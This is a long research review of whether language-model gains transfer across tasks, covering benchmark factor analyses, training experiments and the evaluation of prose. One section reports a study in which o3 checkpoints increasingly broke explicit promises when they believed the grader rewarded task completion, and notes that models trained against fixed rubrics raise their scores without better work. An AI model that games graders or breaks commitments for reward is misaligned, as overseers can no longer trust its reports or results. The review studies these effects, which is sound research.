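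Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The confidence interval for this small improvement excluded zero, but the improvement held only for linear prediction methods and reversed for methods based on decision trees. It was also slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra factors do not seem to capture anything special about professional work. Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone would suffice, since the predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks.

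A system's general level of ability doesn't capture everything predictable about its benchmark scores. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) predicts each system's accuracy on a benchmark from two general factors, fitted to its scores on other benchmarks. Adding a language model's estimate of that accuracy cut the squared error of the predictions by 42%, so much of what the general factors missed was not noise.

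### How a time trend can produce a general factor

New models tend to beat old ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. For example, developers could assign a separate team to each of five unrelated abilities, and all five teams could make steady progress. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each score and the remaining variance is unrelated across scores, each score has a correlation of √0.6 with date. Every pair of scores then correlates at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. The first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variance, even though progress on one ability never helped another.

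Benchmark scores correlate strongly with model release date. In Krakauer's data on models from 2019 to 2025, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built a different capability measure, which had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models and 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504. Zhu considered these correlations weak evidence for the measure, since "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks".

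How strongly benchmarks correlate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate strongly, because models far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* reports that an attempt to group benchmarks by content grouped them by release date instead, because benchmarks from the same period had tested the same models.

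One remedy is to subtract the trend. The researcher fits a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyses how far each model lies above or below it. In the imaginary case of five separate teams, all the correlations would disappear and the first component's share would fall to 20%. Nothing so drastic happens with real data:

| Source | What was removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
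| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, open models | Model size | Mean correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The last row comes from Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which covers 19 reasoning and language tasks. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns argued that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for a model's parameter count. Developers of leading models rarely publish that count, so Zhu used release date instead. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the share may not have fallen at all. When Zhu counted each model once, rather than once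 per reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

Something besides date and size therefore seems to connect the scores, but it may not be transfer. A rich developer can pay for better training in mathematics, coding and science, and its models will then beat a poorer rival's on all three in any given month. On the other hand, if a single underlying ability had improved steadily and raised every score, subtracting the time trend would erase much of the evidence for it. The adjusted share could therefore overstate or understate the amount of transfer.

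The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns found a dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, but a model that included size and used rescaled scores split it into two factors with 41% and 36%. Most of that change came from the rescaling, since rescaling alone gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. When Zhu rescaled the scores in a similar way, the first factor's share rose instead, to 91.8%. This dependence on scale makes it harder to read a rate of progress from a general index. Lewis compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the size of a one-point step also depends on modelling assumptions.

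### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

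The difference matters most for abilities that have no score. In the deep world, research judgement should improve along with mathematics, though not necessarily at the same rate. In the contingent world, a developer has to pay for research judgement separately and has trouble telling whether the money helped. Progress in hard-to-measure abilities could then be much slower, even if every benchmark score kept rising.

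Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent reading. If Anthropic's work on coding agents had raised one deep ability, its models should also have become exceptional at advanced mathematics, but at the time they had not. Developers also spent heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general training were enough. Epoch AI admits that neither observation is strong evidence. A developer might buy industry-specific data and still get a good deal of transfer.

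Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores on SWE-bench, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, for 34 models from ten companies. The scores correlated at 0.72, and a model with one more point on SWE-bench had on average about half a point more on GPQA. But this difference varied by company, and was 1.15 points among Google's models and 0.23 among DeepSeek's.

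If one ability determined both scores, the slopes should be similar wherever models score in the same range. Amin treats the slope as a measure of the quality of a company's training methods, but the data can't support that. Google and DeepSeek each had about five releases, and most of the scores came from the companies themselves. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation when answering, without retraining it, moved it by 7.8 points relative to the overall trend, so differences in test settings could explain part of the gap. The figures are still a good reason not to apply an average slope to every developer.

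Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data, then checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make departures from the general pattern seem more common than they are.

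Forecasting comes close to such a test, because a model cannot have seen the outcomes of future events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between Epoch AI's index and scores on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, across 17 models. The 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.88, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. The narrow range of the forecasting scores, from 54.6 to 61.1, may have weakened the correlation.

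A better test would compare models released before and after a new benchmark, because developers could not have prepared the earlier models for it. If the later models scored much higher on it than their results on older tests implied, developers had probably prepared them for it. If the new and older scores were related in the same way for both groups, that would support the view that scores reflect a general ability. Training a model on one kind of task and measuring its performance on others would be better still, because the researcher would know what caused any change.

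### Uneven preparation

Developers also prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees. A developer that doesn't cheat by training on the test questions might still include many multiple-choice questions in its training data because it knows that popular benchmarks use them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt gave every model the same additional training on material relevant to a benchmark before testing it. Much of the apparent advantage of newer model families over older ones trained with similar computation then disappeared.

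*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), by Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, extends the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. After equal preparation, the benchmarks ranked the models much more similarly, and a single dimension nearly described the whole table of scores. This favours the deep reading, because it suggests that many differences between models reflect practice with a type of task more than a lasting lack of ability.

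But the equal preparation shows a model's potential, while users get only the performance that the developer has brought out. The preparation also required examples with known answers, which are scarce for hard-to-measure work. A model could have the potential to judge research proposals well and still do it badly because nobody knew how to train it.

Another approach is to rate the questions before comparing the models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduced ADeLe, a system that rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A model's level on each scale is the demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. The resulting profiles are uneven. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while training models to reason at length helped more with demands such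 as logic and abstraction. A single average score would not show whether knowledge or reasoning had improved.

### Whether the link weakens among newer models

Forecasters extrapolate from the strongest and newest models, so they need to know whether the correlations are weakening among those models. Few studies have tested this directly. Krakauer compared successive periods. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared weaker and stronger models on a leaderboard of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, split 53 models by release date. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) includes a much smaller early comparison.

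| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Four periods from 2019 to 2025, with 3, 8, 7 and 4 models | First component's share was 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 open models in order of average score | Correlations strengthened up to the upper-middle models, then weakened among the strongest |
| Desai and colleagues | 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 later ones | Tests of different abilities were equally hard to tell apart in both groups |
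| *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* | Eight models in three groups by size | Correlations were stronger among larger models |

The last of Krakauer's figures, which look like the clearest sign of a weakening link, comes from only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. Three of its four benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, were also old tests on which leading models had little room left to improve. When Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping earlier ones, the first component's share on the same benchmarks stayed above 90%, largely because the comparison still included weak models.

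Sha and Zhao had far more data. They measured the effective number of dimensions in six benchmarks, using the formula

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance that one component takes. The result is 1 if a single component takes everything and 6 if all six components are equal. In groups of 500 models, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper-middle range, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that the best models differ more because their developers have followed different training philosophies. That would fit the contingent reading.

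However, Sha and Zhao sorted the models by the average of the same six scores. Among models with nearly the same average, one that does better on some tests must do worse on others, which distorts the correlations within each group. The leaderboard also dates from 2024 and did not include the leading companies' closed models. In their own example of how much the choice of models can matter, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all the models but −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known ones.

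An apparent trend can come from a test becoming too easy. As coding agents improved on SWE-bench Verified, the effective number of dimensions of their scores fell by 28%, but there was no trend among 70 tasks on which the spread of results had stayed about the same.

The comparison by Desai and colleagues is less directly relevant. They asked whether two tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, agree more than tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. The difference in mean correlation was −0.01 among the older models and 0.00 among the newer ones. This is good evidence that the usual ability labels did not become more meaningful, but the difference would also have stayed near zero if all the correlations had weakened by the same amount. The early study that found stronger correlations among larger models had only two or three models in each group.

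These results show no firm trend. Some hint that the strongest models are becoming more varied, but narrow score ranges and ageing tests could explain much of this. None of the studies compares performance on verifiable tasks with the ability to write good prose or exercise research judgement, so even if correlations between scores were clearly weakening, that would apply only to existing tests.

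### Abilities that have no score

The rules for including benchmarks also limit what these studies can find. Zhu required scores from at least 60 models, which excluded one test of professional work. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human graders, because they wanted to score 53 models automatically. These rules are sensible for a statistical study, but they exclude the abilities forecasters are least certain about. An ability left out of the data cannot lower the first component's share of the variance.

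Using a model judge to supply the missing column of scores creates another problem. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more alike if both used a model judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing. The judged benchmarks in that comparison mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so the effect may differ in size for essays or legal memos. But a new set of judged writing benchmarks could still agree closely because the judges have similar tastes, even if the scores are a poor measure of writing quality.

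A strong general factor also places only loose limits on an ability outside the table. Suppose that the general factor has a correlation of *a* with some benchmark, and that the benchmark has a correlation of *b* with a hidden ability. The correlation between the general factor and the hidden ability can then lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.7, the correlation between research judgement and the general factor could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.94. So even when a benchmark tracks research judgement fairly well and the general factor very closely, research judgement may follow the general factor closely or only weakly. Adding more benchmarks of the usual kind would estimate the general factor more precisely, but researchers would still need to measure research judgement directly in the same models.

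## Training experiments that measure transfer directly

Correlations between benchmark scores don't show whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. An experimenter can test this by training copies of a single model on different kinds of task and testing every copy on all of them. The transfer ratio is the gain on one kind of task from training on another, divided by the gain from direct training with the same budget. A ratio of 100% means that training on the other kind of task works as well as direct training, 0% means that it has no effect, and a negative ratio means that it makes performance worse.

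### Mathematics and conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closest to measuring transfer between verifiable and open-ended work. Earlier comparisons changed the prompts and the reward together, because mathematics training usually uses a verifier, a program that checks answers, while chat training uses a reward model. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately and kept nearly everything else constant.

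The main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, not yet trained as a chat assistant. Each run went through 5,000 prompts fifteen times. All runs used the optimiser PPO, which makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than expected. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects with known answers, or chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

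With a verifier, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer to x, and 0 otherwise

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the model's answer. With a reward model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where *r* is now the reward model's score and the second term is the usual KL penalty. Yin and colleagues set β to zero in every run, so the penalty did not affect the comparison.

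The table gives the main results in per cent. MATH500 and AIME test competition mathematics, and HumanEval tests writing short programs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests, and a judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. Their scores are roughly the percentage of comparisons won.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
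| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training came within 0.6 points of mathematics RLVR on both MATH500 and HumanEval, although it used no reference answers and only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correct reasoning, in which case the chat runs also received some training in correctness.

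RLVR improved conversation much less. The RLVR model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through the mathematics prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen. More data of the same kind may not help much either, since General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions, scored 30.3. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 4.4 points on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on web questions. The reward model seems to help most when good answers can differ in more than the final result.

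The table shows that mathematics RLVR gained 45% as much as direct chat training on AlpacaEval (25.6 points against 56.9) and 71% as much on Arena-Hard (37.7 against 52.9). Chat training gained 93% as much as mathematics RLVR on MATH500 (7.6 points against 8.2) and 61% as much on AIME (4.0 against 6.6).

The table broadly supports Yin and colleagues' claim that transfer is asymmetric, but the ratio for Arena-Hard is higher than the one for AIME. Ratios are also unreliable when direct training produces only a small gain. On OlympiadBench, another mathematics test, chat training gained 4.9 points and mathematics RLVR only 2.6, which gives a ratio of 188%. When Yin and colleagues repeated one training run with a different random seed, the results differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AIME, so the 93% and 61% ratios could both easily have been quite different.

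### How well the ratios hold up

The starting model matters more than anything else in these results. The share of Qwen3-4B-Base's Arena-Hard answers that hit the length limit fell from a quarter before training to 3% after mathematics RLVR. A model that learns to finish its answers will win more comparisons whatever the subject of its training, so part of the apparent transfer is probably the learning of basic abilities that any commercial model already has.

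Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger base model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already knew how to chat. Their scores give these ratios:

| Starting model | Mathematics to AlpacaEval | Mathematics to Arena-Hard | Chat to MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% | 113% |

For the Llama model, RLVR added 2.5 of a possible 14.3 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 of 19.9 on Arena-Hard. This result is the most relevant for forecasting, because developers of leading models are improving systems that already converse well. But RLVR raised this model's MATH500 score by only 3.2 points, so there was little improvement to transfer. The model also comes from a different family, which could affect the results as much as its chat training.

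The open-ended scores also depend on a model judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, whose preferences may resemble those of the reward model. If so, the scores would overstate the gains from chat training, and the transfer ratio would be too low. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assess three of the trained models. The chat-trained model still won, but its AlpacaEval lead over the mathematics RLVR model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 (21.9 against 8.9). Gemini did not judge the untrained model, but scores can't fall below zero, so the ratio under Gemini is at most 8.9/21.9, or 41%. The AlpacaEval ratio is therefore low under both judges, though two model judges can share preferences that human readers lack.

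A transfer ratio also depends on the training budget. Chat training scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, and was still climbing steadily, whereas RLVR had nearly stopped improving. The ratio fell from 60% after five passes through the 5,000 prompts to 45% after fifteen, and would probably fall further with a larger budget. The exact percentages may not hold for leading models, because the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, wrote short answers without extended reasoning and trained for only a few hours.

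### Why other studies find less transfer, or more

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not improved in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers.

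Both methods raised mathematics scores a great deal, but they had opposite effects on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, supervised training cut the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 70.0%. Huan and colleagues summarised such results in a transferability index:

index = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics × 100

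The index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for supervised training. It divides by the gain in mathematics rather than by the gain direct training would have achieved, so it is not a transfer ratio. Most of the +29.3 comes from one test of conversational question answering, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. That is a relative gain of 182% because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the index would be about +5. The evidence that supervised training did harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

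The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, with or without rewards. This kind of training mostly changes how often a model gives answers it could already have given. Training a model to imitate another model's text can shift its whole way of writing, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

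Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, found little transfer even between closely related programming tasks. They built three tests from Django, the web framework behind 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tests involved writing missing code from a description, completing half-written code and repairing broken code. They ran these tests, plus a set of self-contained programming puzzles, on seven public models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench. That training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the four other tests, the models did worse than before the training in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. Many of the changes were small, and each model had one attempt per task, so the results are closer to no transfer than to general harm.

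Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on each Django task separately, so true transfer ratios can be calculated. For a 32-billion-parameter model, training directly on writing code raised the score on that task by 7.0 points, while training on repair raised it by 5.0, a ratio of 71%. Training directly on repair raised the repair score by 8.9 points, but training on completion lowered it by 22.8, a ratio of −256%. The training was supervised and each run used a single task format, which probably explains much of the damage.

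Two studies by the data company Surge AI found considerably more transfer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On office tasks held back from training, it rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Dividing the first gain by the second wouldn't give a transfer ratio either, because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, they didn't train a comparison model on an equal budget of software tasks.

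Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks that they tried:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Main difference from the training tasks |
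|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Unfamiliar agent software |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Projects lasting hours, unfamiliar agent software |

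Some of these gains were measured on few tasks. SWE-Marathon has only 20, and the model solved one before training and five afterwards. The combined improvement was still statistically significant across the benchmarks released after Mehta and colleagues had collected their training data. Surge AI built the training tasks in both studies, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they teach general skills.

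The studies differ in several ways at once, so only comparisons within a study can separate the causes. The training method is the best-supported explanation for whether gains transfer. Huan's experiment supports it, and when Yin and colleagues used supervised training on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, the model's MATH500 score fell by 5.8 points. Of the seven models that Shibaev and colleagues tested, only DeepSWE-Preview did better on most of the other tests, and according to Mehta and colleagues, its developers had used reinforcement learning alone. But supervised training doesn't always prevent transfer. Ritchie and colleagues found transfer after training a model on 3,000 examples of another model's office work and then using reinforcement learning, though some of the gain may have come from imitating the other model.

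Training on a broader range of tasks probably helps transfer, but there is little controlled evidence. In Yin's experiment, replacing mathematics problems with verifiable questions from many subjects raised the transfer ratio on AlpacaEval from 45% to 54%. For the Llama model, however, the broader questions were no better, and its Arena-Hard score fell slightly. Ritchie and colleagues used office tasks that covered 27 categories and many tools, so tricks specific to one spreadsheet program would have earned little reward. But they did not train on a narrower set for comparison.

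The effect of model size is harder to assess. The studies that found the most transfer used by far the largest models, which might have more knowledge for training to draw out. But in Yin's experiment, doubling the size of the base model left the AlpacaEval ratio almost unchanged and lowered the Arena-Hard ratio.

The distance between training and test matters most when interpreting these results. Office work and software engineering are very different subjects, but programs graded both, as well as all six coding benchmarks and all of Huan's tests. These studies show that training can carry over to new subjects, tools and lengths of task. Of the experiments here, only Yin's measures transfer from verifiable training to open-ended answers, and the ratio was low for the model that could already chat.

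### Making open-ended work trainable

Developers could avoid relying on transfer if they found a reward for open-ended work itself. One approach uses rubrics. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe a method called Rubrics as Rewards, which Gunjal and colleagues had developed. For a prompt *q*, an answer *o* and a rubric *r*, the reward is

R(q, o; r) = the judge's score for o, given q and r, on a scale from 0 to 1

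The judge is often a larger model than the one being trained. The judge's score replaces a verifier's pass or fail, and the rest of the training can stay the same.

A model trained against a fixed rubric soon learns to raise its score without improving its work. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write short stories with a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Similarly, in the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the proxy score kept rising after quality had peaked.

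Their remedy relies on a model often being able to recognise the better of two stories even if it can't reliably write one as good. To check this, they had a model write several stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred the chosen story to a single random attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from.

They then had a frozen copy of the original model judge the new stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps they added a criterion, gave it half the total weight and divided the other half equally among the earlier ones. When they added the fifth criterion, for example, it counted for a half and each of the other four for an eighth. The reward therefore changed before the model could fully exploit it.

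The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where a model judge compares stories, it beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, it scored 80.9 and the fixed-rubric model scored 80.3, up from the original's 77.0, so its advantage over the fixed-rubric model varied by test.

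The human preference is good evidence that developers can train a model to write better fiction without a verifier. It isn't evidence of transfer, because the model improved at the same task it was trained on, writing stories. The new contribution is a usable measure of story quality. A better rubric increases the gain from direct training on fiction, which is the denominator of the transfer ratio. If direct training becomes twice as effective while mathematics training helps fiction as much as before, the ratio from mathematics to fiction halves.

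The distinction affects forecasts because transfer would improve every field at once, including ones nobody has thought to measure. With rubrics, someone has to find suitable criteria and a competent judge for each field, then check that the scores still track quality as training continues. That may be feasible for health advice or short stories, where people can judge an answer in minutes, but it's much harder for the choice of a research programme.

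### Finishing work or pleasing graders

The studies that found transfer also examined what the models had learned. Mehta and colleagues argue that they learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. Before training, Kimi's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137.

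When a benchmark gives credit only for meeting every requirement, a model that becomes slightly more careful can score much higher. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time meets all of them in 36% of attempts. At 98%, it meets all of them in 67%, so a gain of 3 percentage points on each requirement nearly doubles the score. Greater carefulness would be useful in almost any job with clear instructions, but it may do little for work where the hard part is deciding what to do.

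Ritchie and colleagues report similar changes after office training. Across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and solved more problems while adding about a quarter as many lines of code as before. The detailed comparisons in both studies are weaker evidence, because the researchers focused on tasks that the model solved only after training.

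Training against graders might also teach a model to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

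To measure the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. For an early version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

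Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, on average, across 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over harmless style choices. When the invented documents described two parties other than the grader disagreeing, the effect changed comparatively little over the training run. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anyone's preferences.

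The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but one failed replication can't show whether that is the reason.

Training on many kinds of task probably helps useful skills transfer, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes this and illustrates it with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that helps with only one kind is practised in 1% of the training, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help throughout. Checking one's work also helps throughout, so the argument doesn't show which strategy will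 dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which could help test such arguments.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart using benchmarks. Reading the instructions closely and testing its work, the habits Mehta and colleagues observed, would also help a reward-seeking model satisfy a hidden grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) stresses that reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model might consider cheating on a test, conclude that a grader would catch it, and do the job properly.

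If transfer comes from careful habits, it should extend to work that nobody grades. Skill at pleasing graders would raise scores on any benchmark with a grader, including a model that judges essays, but might add nothing where the model being tested expects no grader or where the grader can't recognise good work. If part of the measured transfer comes from that skill, benchmark results will overstate the improvement in unmeasured abilities. Højmark's method could help estimate how much, but none of the transfer studies used it.

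### Two guesses at the size of transfer

The AI researchers Gavin Leech and Jacob Pfau gave rough estimates of transfer in an online exchange. Leech proposed dividing the normalised improvement on non-verifiable tasks by the normalised improvement on verifiable ones, and guessed that the result was under 10%. Pfau asked how many times more samples a developer needs to reach the same performance on a task by training on a different task instead of training on it directly. Pfau's best guess was 3 to 10 times for closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and comparing the clarity of two proofs.

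Leech sounds far more pessimistic, but they were estimating different quantities. How Pfau's multiple translates into a transfer ratio depends on how quickly the returns to training diminish. With 10,000 samples, the ratio would be:

| How the gain grows with samples | 3 times more samples needed | 10 times more samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 33% | 10% |
| With its square root | 58% | 32% |
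| With its logarithm | 88% | 75% |

Returns to training usually diminish, so Pfau's guess is compatible with a fairly high transfer ratio. Pfau acknowledged that diminishing returns mean the multiple isn't constant.

Yin's results allow a rough check of Pfau's guess. The small Qwen model scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval after training on 5,000 mathematics prompts and 34.8 after training on 1,000 chat prompts. Matching the chat result would therefore take more than five times as many mathematics prompts, and perhaps no number would be enough, because RLVR had nearly levelled off. This looks worse than Pfau's guess, although general conversation is further from mathematics than judging proofs is.

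The spillover Leech guessed at depends heavily on how one normalises the gains, which Leech did not specify. Mathematics RLVR closed 29% of the gap between the Qwen model's MATH500 score and 100%, and 27% of the corresponding gap on AlpacaEval, which gives a spillover of 93%. Dividing each gain by the starting score instead, as Huan's index does, would give a spillover of about 5,200%, because the model started at only 4.3% on AlpacaEval. Even for the Llama model, the first method gives 56% on AlpacaEval and 29% on Arena-Hard, well above Leech's guess. The transfer ratios for the same two tests were 17% and 6%.

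## Writing: what readers and judges find across model generations

The experiment by Yin and colleagues measured transfer to open-ended answers in small models. Released models provide a rougher test on a much larger scale. Between 2024 and late 2026, developers worked hard on mathematics and code, and scores in both rose steeply. If those gains carry over to prose, readers who don't know which model wrote a text should increasingly prefer the newer one. The available comparisons suggest that prose did improve, but unevenly, and with one decline that OpenAI has admitted. Nobody has measured the improvement in a way that allows direct comparison with the gains in mathematics or code.

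### Five ways of judging prose

Most evidence about writing comes from one of five methods, which favour different qualities.

| Method | What it tends to reward | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison by experts | Voice, control of language, details that serve the whole piece | What ordinary readers enjoy, and faults that appear only in long works |
| Votes by the public | Clarity, flow, a strong first impression | Restraint, and errors that only a slow reading reveals |
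| Model judges | Structure, detail, visible literary effort | Surprise, and whether the effects work on a reader |
| Checks of stated constraints | Obedience to the brief | Nearly everything else |
| Effects on readers | Changes in belief or behaviour | Style and truth |

Checking whether a text meets set constraints covers only the verifiable part of writing. Surge AI gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon, which a worthless poem can satisfy. Measuring how a text affects readers removes the need for a judge, but a text can change minds without being well written.

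Experts and the public look for different things in writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked both groups to explain their choices between literary passages. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. Public votes can also be rushed. Surge AI argues that users of LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, often vote after a few seconds, which favours confident prose and polished formatting.

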